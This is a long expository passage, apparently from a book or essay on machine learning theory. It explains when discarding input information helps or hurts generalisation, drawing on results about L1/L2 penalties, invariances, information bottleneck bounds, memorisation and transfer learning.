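The L2 version is much more sensitive to irrelevant features. It is one of many rotation-invariant learners, whose predictions stay the same if we rotate all the training and test inputs. Ng proved that for any such learner, there is a problem with n features, only one of them relevant, that takes at least on the order of n/ε examples to learn with an error of at most ε. The answer in this problem is "yes" whenever the relevant feature exceeds a threshold. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies this minimum number of examples by a thousand.

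The reason is that a rotation-invariant learner can't treat the original features as special. For this learner, a boundary that depends on one feature is no simpler than a boundary tilted at any other angle, and every extra feature adds another direction in which the boundary could tilt. For example, a classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the first of two features. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives weights of about (0.71, 0.71), which use both. The sum of squares, which the L2 penalty uses, is 1 in each case. The sum of absolute values, which the L1 penalty uses, rises from 1 to 1.41, so only the L1 penalty favours the classifier with one feature.

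In Ng's experiments, each learner had 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of which mattered. The L1 version's error stayed very low throughout, while the L2 version's error rapidly approached 50%, or chance. The results were similar with three relevant features. Ng's list of rotation-invariant learners also includes the perceptron, support vector machines with most kernels, and multilayer networks trained in the usual way from symmetrically distributed random weights, but not decision trees that split on one feature at a time.

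The theorem about rotation-invariant learners concerns the worst case, so support vector machines, for example, can still work well with very many features if the gap between the two classes is wide compared with the spread of the data. Irrelevant features worsen their performance by increasing the spread without widening the gap.

These results show that the value of discarding information depends on the format of the features as well as on the learner. Removing 999 irrelevant features beforehand would let the L2 learner generalise well but would help the L1 learner little. But if we first rotate the features, which loses no information, the one relevant property is spread over all 1,000 of them, and the L1 learner loses its advantage. The choice of features in an L1 penalty is therefore part of the inductive bias, as is the choice of language when measuring program length.

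### Known symmetries

Sometimes we know in advance that certain changes to an input don't affect the answer. Rotating a molecule, for example, doesn't change its energy. A set of transformations that we can combine and undo is called a group. A target f is invariant to a group G if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in G and every input x. An encoder that gives x and gx the same representation discards information we know is irrelevant.

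Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated how much data this saves. They studied kernel ridge regression, a kernel method that penalises complicated functions, and compared an ordinary kernel with one that respects the symmetry. With n noisy examples, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most proportional to

(σ² vol(M/G) / n)^(s / (s + d/2))

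Here σ² is the noise variance, and s is the number of derivatives the target has, a measure of its smoothness. M is the space of inputs, and M/G is the smaller space we get by merging inputs that the group G can turn into one another. It has volume vol(M/G) and dimension d.

Symmetry under a finite group of |G| transformations divides the volume by |G|, which has the same effect on the formula as multiplying the number of examples by |G|. A continuous group can also lower the dimension d. Suppose the inputs are points on a globe and the target depends only on latitude, so rotating the globe about its axis doesn't change it. The space of inputs has two dimensions, but merging all points at the same latitude reduces d to 1. If s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and reducing the error tenfold takes about 18 times as many examples instead of 32.

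Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The lookup table behaves in much the same way, although their theorem doesn't cover it. The 4 colours and 16 positions give 64 combinations that we can cycle through without changing the shape, and the shape encoder reached 99% accuracy with 67 times fewer pictures.

*Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to two-layer networks. It proves that building in the symmetry never increases the complexity of the model class, by a standard measure, and that the entire improvement in its bound comes from one factor that depends on the group.

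A learner can sometimes work out from the data which information a symmetry makes irrelevant. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, point out that standard methods such as kernel ridge regression generally don't return an invariant function, even when the target is invariant. They give an algorithm that discovers an unknown symmetry and, for regression on a finite number of features, needs no more examples than the best method that knows the symmetry in advance, up to constant factors. The algorithm needs a finite group of candidate transformations, and the true symmetries must make up a large enough share of the candidates.

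Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested what happens when the assumed symmetry is wrong. The inputs were points in a ring, and the correct answer alternated between "yes" and "no" around it, with n regions of each. Turning the ring by 1/n of a circle therefore leaves every answer the same. One small network averaged its outputs over the n rotations that preserve the answers. Another averaged over n rotations spaced only 0.7 times as far apart.

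The network with the wrong rotations did worse than a network with no constraint at all. We should expect this, because averaging over the wrong rotations merges petals with gaps, which discards information the task needs. The size of the benefit from the correct rotations is much less certain. In theory, doubling n should double the saving in data relative to an unconstrained network, a rate of 1. Adly's main estimate was 1.28, but the more cautious confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repetition with a finer range of sample sizes gave −0.82. Adly calls the study exploratory and is most confident in the result for the wrong rotations.

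### A bound with two kinds of information

The results so far concern particular learners. The information bottleneck, which trades bits about the input against bits about the target, suggests more generally that the fewer irrelevant bits a representation keeps, the better a model should generalise. This was mostly intuition for two decades, until Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues proved a version of it for deep networks in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023).

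The theorem bounds the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new inputs and its average loss on the training set. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the bound is

gap ≤ √((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n)

The number of irrelevant bits in the representation, I(X;Z|Y), is 0 for the shape encoder and 6 for an encoder that keeps the whole picture. An earlier conjecture by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used I(X;Z), which counts all the bits the representation keeps about the input. This can't be zero in a useful representation, because some of those bits are needed for the answer.

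The second term, I(φ;S), measures how much information the encoder φ itself, rather than its output, contains about the training set S. It is zero if we fix the encoder before seeing any training data, and positive if we train the encoder on the same examples as the readout.

The last quantity, n, is the number of training examples. Because of the square root, quadrupling n halves the bound, as does removing three quarters of the information in the numerator. The bound holds for any layer we treat as the encoder's output, so we can pick the layer that gives the smallest value.

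The conjecture had 2 to the power of I(X;Z) where the theorem has a sum of bits. For the pictures, that power is 512 for an encoder that keeps everything and 8 for the shape encoder, the same as the number of entries in the lookup table. The sum is much smaller than the exponential, but partly because the short formula leaves out some factors. Suppose the pictures had 20 irrelevant bits instead of 6, which makes 8.4 million different pictures. A lookup table trained on a million of them would make no training errors but would misname about 78% of new pictures. The formula gives √(20/1,000,000), or less than 0.005. The omitted factors level off as n grows, but they can depend on the encoder and readout, and here they would have to account for a more than 150-fold difference. So the formula is more useful for seeing which quantities matter than for calculating how many examples we need.

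Kawaguchi and colleagues also trained 540 image networks on CIFAR-10 and checked how well estimates of these quantities predicted the gap in loss. When each measure was taken from the layer where it was lowest, the irrelevant information alone had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap, and adding the information about the training set raised this to 0.85. The addition made less difference to the rank correlation, which was 0.85 for the irrelevant information averaged over layers and 0.86 for the best combined measure. The networks also differed in architecture, batch size and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), so these correlations don't establish that discarding information caused the smaller gaps. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control generalisation, but not a necessary one. For example, the learner that assumed only one property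 mattered generalised almost perfectly from a representation with 6 irrelevant bits.

### Details of an input and details of the training set

The two terms in the bound correspond to discarding details of each input and to not memorising the training set. People often confuse these when they say that a model should forget, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other.

Consider an encoder that has memorised 50 training pictures. It outputs the correct shape number for each of those and 1 for every other picture, and the readout simply reports the number. There are no training errors. The encoder keeps only about 0.6 bits about a picture, far fewer than the 3 bits of the shape encoder, since its output is nearly always 1. But on new pictures, it does no better than the lookup table that kept everything:

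| Encoder, with 50 training pictures | Irrelevant bits kept, I(X;Z\|Y) | Bits about the training set, I(φ;S) | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, fixed in advance | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Whole picture, fixed in advance | 6 | 0 | 21% |
| Memorised labels | 0.4 | about 200 | 21% |

The two fixed encoders have the same accuracies as the lookup table. The 200 bits in the last row reflect the fact that someone who inspected the encoder could identify nearly all the training pictures. Kawaguchi and colleagues credit a counterexample of this kind to Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues. The counterexample refutes the earlier conjecture for trained encoders by showing that an encoder can compress its inputs heavily and still overfit as badly as possible.

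Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2022), in *Information bottleneck theory of high-dimensional regression*, define overfitting as the number of bits a fitted model memorises from its training set that have nothing to do with the process that generated the data. They calculated that, for linear regression with P weights and N examples, this number rises with N until N is close to P and then falls, provided the model captures a fixed share of the relevant information available. It falls because later examples largely repeat what earlier ones contained, which makes it easier to separate the signal from the noise. More data can therefore reduce memorisation without any change in how much detail the model uses from each input.

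Making an encoder discard more information about its input can also lead it to store more about its training set. Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, use the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues to argue that brains improve their memories by removing details that don't predict anything, such as the lighting in a restaurant when the quality of the food is what matters. They note that adding layers to make an encoder discard more usually also gives it more capacity to store the training set. In their own model, they avoided this by freezing the encoder and training a separate component to compress its output. They trained that component on one half of the training data and the readout on the other, so that the compression could not depend on the examples the readout had seen.

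Memorisation isn't always harmful, since a model may have to memorise rare cases to get them right. But the table shows why a small I(X;Z) is weak evidence that a trained network will generalise.

### Do networks discard information as they train?

An engineer can add a penalty for irrelevant information, but according to a more ambitious theory, ordinary training removes it without one. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on random samples of the 4,096 patterns that 12 binary inputs can form. During training, they used all 4,096 patterns to calculate how much information each layer contained about the input and about the label.

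Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that a network's layers gained information about the label during a short first phase of training. In a second, much longer phase, after the training error had become small, the layers lost information about the input. They attributed this loss of information to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which bases each update on a small sample of the data. They believed this compression largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

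Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested these claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first released in 2018). They concluded that none of the three (the two phases, the link between compression and generalisation, and the role of randomness) is true in general. The original networks used tanh units, which squash any number into the range from −1 to 1. Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and keep positive numbers unchanged, even though ReLU networks are widely used and generalise well. They also reproduced the original compression with a training method that uses the whole dataset for every update, so randomness can't have been the cause.

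Much of the disagreement comes from how information is measured. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and treated all outputs in a bin as the same. Suppose a tanh unit receives the values 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 for three inputs. Its outputs are 0.72, 0.83 and 0.91, which fall in three different bins. If training then doubles the unit's weights, the values become 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, and the outputs are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.995. All three now fall in the last bin, so the estimated information has fallen. But the outputs still differ, and anyone who measured them precisely enough could recover the inputs. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so larger weights don't crowd its outputs together in this way.

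Using finer bins doesn't avoid the problem. If inputs vary continuously and the network adds no noise, the true mutual information is usually infinite, both before and after training. Estimates are finite only because researchers bin the values or add noise to the representation for the analysis. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that binning and a noise-based method led to different interpretations for a ResNet (a type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, and that the noise-based method produced no interpretable pattern. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings about compression to estimators that are sensitive to their settings and biased on samples of realistic size.

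Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite values by studying networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Even then, a sample of 1,000 inputs cannot yield an estimate above log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however much information a layer holds. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated that 10,000 samples are enough for a layer of up to ten such units. Some earlier studies used far too few, such as 60,000 samples for layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible outputs.

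They then trained 375 small networks on four datasets. In most cases, a layer's information about the input fell by at least a quarter from its peak. The last hidden layer of one network for recognising handwritten digits kept only slightly more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information about the input, which suggests that it used roughly one pattern per digit. The network's accuracy was 96.8%, so it had come close to a minimal sufficient representation.

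But more compressed networks did not consistently generalise better. Nothnagel and Geiger examined 19 layers from 14 groups of networks. Within a group, the networks differed in their random starting weights and in settings such as weight decay. For 12 of the layers, the networks that kept less information about the input were significantly less accurate on held-out data. For 4 layers they were significantly more accurate, and for the other 3 there was no significant relationship. Two of the 12 layers were too wide for reliable estimates, but the conclusion holds without them. One explanation is that compression can also remove relevant information, as when weight decay is so strong that the network can't fit the task.

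This result counts against the idea that compression in general explains generalisation. It is weaker evidence against the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, which concerns only the irrelevant bits and the gap between training and test loss. Nothnagel and Geiger correlated accuracy with the total number of bits about the input, including the useful ones. Saxe and colleagues had found that this total can keep rising even while the hidden layers compress irrelevant information. They gave networks inputs with separate relevant and irrelevant parts, and the hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part while the networks were learning to fit the labels, not in a later phase.

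In some networks, compression does continue long after the training set has been fitted. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, trace this to neural collapse, in which a network's representations of all the training examples in a class draw together around their average. They add a little noise of variance σ² to each representation and prove that

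I(X;Z|Y) ≤ V / 2σ²

where V is the average squared distance between a representation and the average for its class, after rescaling, and the information is in natural units instead of bits. They also prove that a smaller V tightens a bound on test error. Depending on the strength of weight decay, V can keep shrinking long after the network has fitted its training data, which would produce a late compression phase and, in some cases, a late improvement in accuracy.

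Sakamoto and Sato's explanation is helpful partly because it is geometric. V directly measures how tightly the network clusters inputs with the same label, and tight clusters make a class easy to separate from the others. The network may have formed these clusters without destroying any information. The bound also depends on σ, which the researcher chooses, and halving σ quadruples the bound without any change to the network.

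In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used a linear decoder, instead of mutual information, to measure how much of each layer's input can be recovered from its output. In seven of the nine ImageNet-trained networks they examined, among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the share of the input's variance that the decoder could reconstruct fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. But much of that loss doesn't depend on learning. A layer must lose some information when it has fewer outputs than its input has independent directions, and the ratio of outputs to independent directions strongly predicted recoverability in every network. Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones affected recoverability differently from network to network. So a deep layer may lose most of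 the detail in its input without having learned what to discard.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that training often makes a network's representations of examples from the same class more alike, but little support for the original claim that a separate compression phase explains why deep learning generalises.

### Four conditions

Discarding part of the input should improve generalisation if four things are true.

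1. The discarded part is irrelevant given what the encoder keeps, so that I(X;Y|Z) = 0. It isn't enough for it to be uninformative on its own. As in the example of the remainder after dividing by 4, a shape feature that reveals nothing about colour by itself can be essential alongside another feature.
2. It stays irrelevant when people use the model. With the training set in which only triangles are red, for example, an encoder could keep "red" and discard the shape, but this would work only until colour and shape became independent.
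3. Examples are scarce for a learner as flexible as the one we are using. With 5,000 training pictures, the lookup table that keeps everything is right more than 99.99% of the time, so the shape encoder can hardly improve on it.
4. The learner would not ignore the irrelevant part unaided. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty usually ignores most irrelevant features, and a rotation-invariant learner may need many more examples to do so.

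Discarding irrelevant information is unnecessary but harmless if examples are plentiful or the learner already ignores it. Discarding information the task needs is more serious, because extra labels can't make up for it. We can check for this by training the same learner with and without the information and comparing the two versions on held-out data. But held-out data from the training distribution can't show that a property will become relevant after the distribution changes. To anticipate that, we need to know something about where people will use the model.

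## When discarding information makes predictions worse

Image networks usually lose much of the detail in a photograph from layer to layer, but some classify photographs well without losing it. In several other situations, discarding information that seems useless makes a model less accurate.

### Networks that keep the whole input

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built *i-RevNet*, a network that cannot discard any information before its final readout. Each block splits its input into two halves, *a* and *b*, and outputs *b* followed by *a* + *F*(*b*), where *F* is an ordinary stack of layers. Calculating *F*(*b*) from the first half of the output and subtracting it from the second recovers *a*, even if *F* itself is not reversible. For example, if *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *F* squares its input, the block outputs 5 and 28, and 28 − 5² = 3.

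| Network | Reversible before the readout | Parameters | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet, a partly reversible design | no | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, large version | yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, small version | yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

The large version matched the ResNet's error but had seven times as many parameters. The small version did 2 points worse, and Jacobsen and colleagues think more tuning would narrow the gap. They could reconstruct photographs from the small network's last layer with a relative error of about 3 in a million. A network can therefore be accurate on new photographs without its hidden layers losing information.

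The readout still discards nearly everything, since it averages over the positions in the image and then outputs 1,000 class scores. The hidden layers also became insensitive to most changes in the image. Each input photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers, so it can change in about 150,000 independent directions. For a typical photograph, 1,000 directions accounted for 80% of the representation's sensitivity and 10,000 for 97%. A little noise in the representation would hide changes in most of the other directions. Linear classifiers also became more accurate from layer to layer, as they do in an ordinary ResNet, so the network had arranged the photographs by class without giving any two of them the same representation.

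### Examples that a learner has to store

Keeping irrelevant detail did the reversible network little harm, and on some tasks a learner can't do well without it. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, study a task in which every example is a string of bits from one of many clusters, and the learner has to name the cluster. With 1,000 equally common clusters and strings of 10,000 bits, it could work like this:

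1. Each cluster fixes the values of about 600 positions, chosen at random. All its examples share those values.
2. The other 9,400 or so bits of each example are coin tosses.
3. The learner receives 1,000 labelled examples. About 368 of the clusters appear exactly once, and about as many don't appear at all.
4. If a cluster has appeared only once, the learner can't tell which of that example's bits are fixed and which are coin tosses.
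5. A new example from the same cluster agrees with the stored one at all 600 fixed positions and about half of the others, or 5,300 positions in total. Examples from different clusters agree at about 5,000 positions, give or take 50. The learner can therefore name the cluster by finding the stored example that agrees most with the new one.

This comparison relies on a small excess of agreement spread over the whole string. If the learner stores only half of the positions, the excess halves, but the random variation falls by only about 30%. I calculated the effect for a learner that has one example from each of the 1,000 clusters:

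| Positions stored per example | Average agreement, same cluster | Average agreement, different clusters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,300 | 5,000 ± 50 | 99.5% |
| 5,000 | 2,650 | 2,500 ± 35 | 83% |
| 2,500 | 1,325 | 1,250 ± 25 | 41% |

A learner that knew the fixed positions would need far less storage. It would need to check only 17 of them for each cluster, because an example from another cluster has only a 1 in 131,072 chance of matching all 17. Storing those positions and their values takes about 250 bits. The learner with one example per cluster has to store thousands of bits, 94% of which are random.

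Brown and colleagues prove that when clusters have only just enough fixed positions for the comparison to work, any learner that comes close to the best accuracy possible with its sample must retain a constant fraction of all the bits in the training set. That fraction does not count what the bits reveal about the clusters themselves. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on artificial data of this kind. By querying a trained classifier, an attacker could recover over 97% of the bits of the examples whose clusters had appeared only once.

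The proof assumes that the clusters are independent, so learning about one cluster reveals nothing about the others. Real categories are often related. Someone who has seen many species of bird knows which details tend to vary within a species, and can ignore them after seeing a single example of a new species. Brown and colleagues expect a weaker version of their result to hold for related clusters, but they haven't proved it. We therefore can't conclude from the theorem how much of what a language model memorises is necessary.

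More examples reduce the need to memorise. With two examples of a cluster, the learner can discard every position where they differ, which removes about half of the coin tosses. After five examples, only about 590 coin-toss positions still agree by chance, and after ten, about 18.

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) calculates how quickly the requirement falls. The learner has n examples of one cluster and must decide whether a new string belongs to it. The proof starts from the correlation between two examples of a cluster, which is 0.06 in the case above because they agree at 53% of positions. A stronger form of the data processing inequality then implies that anything computed from the first example contains at most 0.06² = 0.0036 times as much information about the second as about the first. A model therefore has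 to store about 280 bits about an old example for each bit it gains about a new one.

For Brown and colleagues' clusters, the necessary memorisation is proportional to d/4ⁿ, where d is the length of the string and n is the number of examples, so each additional example divides the memorisation by four. In another problem, each example is a faint copy of the cluster's centre with noise added to every coordinate. No coordinate can be ruled out as pure noise, and the necessary memorisation falls only as d/n. Simple learners match both rates up to logarithmic factors, as long as n is not too large compared with d. Feldman and colleagues also show that when clusters differ in size, those with the fewest training examples contribute most to the necessary memorisation. A training method that limits memorisation, for example to protect privacy, may therefore lose accuracy on rare cases first.

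### Removing a feature that is not in the true rule

The cluster learner stores coin tosses because it can't identify them. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a feature can raise the error even when we know that the true rule doesn't use it and the remaining features determine the answer exactly.

Suppose the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and there is also a spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. Since s can be calculated from z₁ and z₂, it adds no information. The learner sees one example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares.

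- Without s, the learner gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. It predicts 2z₁.
- With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2. It predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

Both learners fit the example perfectly, and neither has any evidence about z₂. The first in effect assumes that z₂ doesn't matter, and the second gives it a weight of α. The true weight is 2, so keeping s reduces the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. For a new case with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the right answer is 4:

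| α | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 |

The features z₁ and z₂ are sufficient with or without s, so sufficiency can't explain the difference. Removing s changes the learner's inductive bias, because it changes which of the many perfect fits has the smallest weights.

Khani and Liang derive the exact condition under which keeping s reduces the error in any linear problem of this kind. Let w be the weight the learner gives to s, and let w* be the weight that would work best for the part of the answer that the training data left undetermined. Keeping s reduces the error if w has the same sign as w* and is less than twice as large. In the example, w = 1 and w* = 2/α. Both weights depend on how the other features vary, so we can't check the condition by looking only at s and y, and balancing a dataset so that s and y are independent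 doesn't guarantee that removing s will help.

Removing a feature can also affect groups differently. Suppose the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the learner also has the feature s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. If it keeps s and is trained on one example in which only z₁ is nonzero, it will give z₂ the right weight and z₃ a weight with the wrong sign. Removing s then raises the error for a group that varies mostly in z₂ and lowers it for one that varies mostly in z₃.

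Khani and Liang found similar differences in an experiment with photographs of celebrities. The task was to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether they were wearing earrings. The networks were trained with 1,000 labelled photographs.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it | Without it, after self-training |
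|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the feature lowered overall accuracy by 1 point, because most people in the photographs wore both or neither. If all four groups were equally common, the same group accuracies would average 73.3% with the feature and 77.6% without it. A shift in the mix of people alone could therefore make the feature harmful. The feature is also harmful if it can change independently of everything else. When the researchers gave each photograph whichever earrings value was worse for the network, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7%, while the network without the feature was unaffected.

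The overall gain from keeping the feature is small, and the experiment doesn't separate the mechanism shown in the linear example from other explanations. With only 1,000 labels, a network recognises lipstick imperfectly, so earrings may simply be a useful extra clue. In a similar experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the advantage of keeping the spurious feature shrank as the number of labels grew.

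The last column of the table shows the results of a partial remedy. The network with the earrings feature first labelled 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and a second network without the feature then trained on both those labels and the original ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without making the second network depend on the feature. Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's dependence on others. When the researchers removed hair colour from a model that used both hair colour and earrings as features, the accuracy with the worst earrings value fell from 68.5% to 66.7%.

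### Better on ImageNet, worse on other tasks

In those experiments, the task stayed the same. Discarding information can hurt predictions much more when a new task has different classes, because the details that vary within an old class may be the ones that distinguish the new classes. For example, a network that has to recognise sports cars doesn't need to tell one car model from another, but someone may later want to reuse its features to do so.

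Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained networks on ImageNet with nine losses, froze the features, and fitted linear readouts to eight other sets of photographs. They also measured class separation, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between any two images. It is close to 1 when each class forms a tight cluster.

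| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, the standard loss | 77.0% | 0.35 | 76.9% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 75.2% | 54.8% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.43 | 75.7% | 56.1% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.60 | 72.3% | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 71.3% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 56.3% | 15.3% |

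The standard loss had the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best features for most of the other tasks. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new tasks was −0.93. The losses differ in other ways too, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied class separation within one loss, cosine softmax, by changing its temperature setting. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 made the class clusters tighter and left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but accuracy at identifying car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

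Tight clusters are useful when the new task has the same classes as the old one. Features with more class separation did better when the researchers fitted a new ImageNet readout to 40,000 images. They also did slightly better on pet photographs, where 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. So the features had overfitted to the choice of classes rather than to the individual training images.

The networks probably kept some of the missing details. Their earlier layers were similar whichever loss function was used, and clear differences appeared only in the last third of the network. When the researchers retrained whole networks on each new task, average accuracy ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4%, and no loss function did significantly better than the standard one. The trade-off therefore mainly affects people who reuse a network's last layer without retraining it. These experiments used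 medium-sized networks and 1,000 classes, and larger datasets with more detailed labels might reduce the trade-off.

Later work has tested the same trade-off by measuring neural collapse, in which the representations of each class draw together. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more collapse were worse for learning new classes (a correlation of −0.60) but better for detecting that an image belonged to none of the old ones (0.77). The second result makes sense because an unfamiliar image stands out more when the familiar classes form tight clusters. Layers at different depths also differ in other ways, so the correlations don't prove that collapse was the cause. Harun and colleagues suggest using an encoder for learning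 new classes, with a penalty that keeps images apart, and a collapsed layer on top of it for detecting unfamiliar images.

The evidence is mixed. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) summarises research from 2022 that found collapse can extend to classes a network has never seen, which would help it learn them from few examples. It also summarises research from 2023 that found limiting collapse during pretraining, the first stage of training, improves transfer.

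*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. To learn a new class from a few examples, we need the class to vary little in the directions that separate it from other classes. Variation in other directions does not harm that task and may be useful for another. In our pictures, for example, red shapes can be spread out by position if the task is to name the colour. The directions that matter therefore depend on the new task.

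*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It derives the error of a linear readout on pretrained features when the patterns that matter in pretraining differ from those that matter in the new task. Either small or large representations can be better, depending on the conditions, with sharp boundaries between the two cases. The results also held for trained autoencoders when there were more samples than features, and the main trends appeared in linear probes of pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

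The problem affects models trained on molecules as well as those trained on photographs. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds cases where pretraining helped little on later tasks or made performance worse. A lower pretraining loss is therefore not a reliable sign of better features.

### Features that training finds and then drops

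Networks can lose useful features even with the standard loss. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2022) attributes this to how training treats redundant features. If a network already has enough features to predict the training labels, another feature doesn't reduce the loss, so weight decay tends to remove it. But a feature that is redundant on the training distribution may not be redundant elsewhere. For example, "triangular" may be redundant when only triangles are red in training, but useful when other shapes can be red too.

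They tested the effect of weight decay by training networks on one collection of small photographs and fitting a linear readout for another:

| Training task | New task | Weight decay | Accuracy on the training task | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | none | 91.4% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | slight | 94.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | none | 70.4% | 78.9% |
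| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | slight | 76.8% | 75.9% |

In both cases, weight decay improved accuracy on the training task but reduced it on the new task. The drop in accuracy was much larger when the network had learned only 10 classes and the new task had 100.

Zhang and Bottou then trained several copies of the same network on ImageNet, with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and joined their features into one long representation. If the copies had all learned the same features, this would make no difference. They compared the accuracy of linear readouts on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals:

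| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| One much wider ResNet-50 | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained together as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately and joined | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately and joined | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% |

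The ten joined networks and the wide network are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the joined networks are 11 points better on iNaturalist. They also have fewer parameters, so size doesn't explain the gain. Training four networks together gave worse results than training them separately, and nearly all of the performance then came from one of the four.

A further experiment suggests that a single training run finds many of these extra features but later loses some of them. The researchers saved five versions of one network at regular intervals during training with large steps, then joined their features. On tasks with only a few examples of each new class, the joined features did about as well as those joined from five separately trained networks, and much better than those of the best single version.

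Joining networks can also help when the inputs shift but the task stays the same. In tissue images from a hospital not in the training data, networks that started from the features of 20 joined networks detected tumours with 76.4% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for those that started from a single network's features. A method designed to find different features reached 78.6%.

Training with different random seeds can't recover a feature that every run neglects. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on pictures much like ours, which varied in shape, colour and texture, and used linear readouts to measure how much of each property remained. Training on one property made it easier to read from the network and the other two harder to read than before training, although readout accuracy for those two usually stayed above chance.

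When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks strongly favoured colour. In some layers, shape was harder to read than it had been before training. Two different network designs both favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Before training, colour was also the easiest of the three to read, and texture was the hardest.

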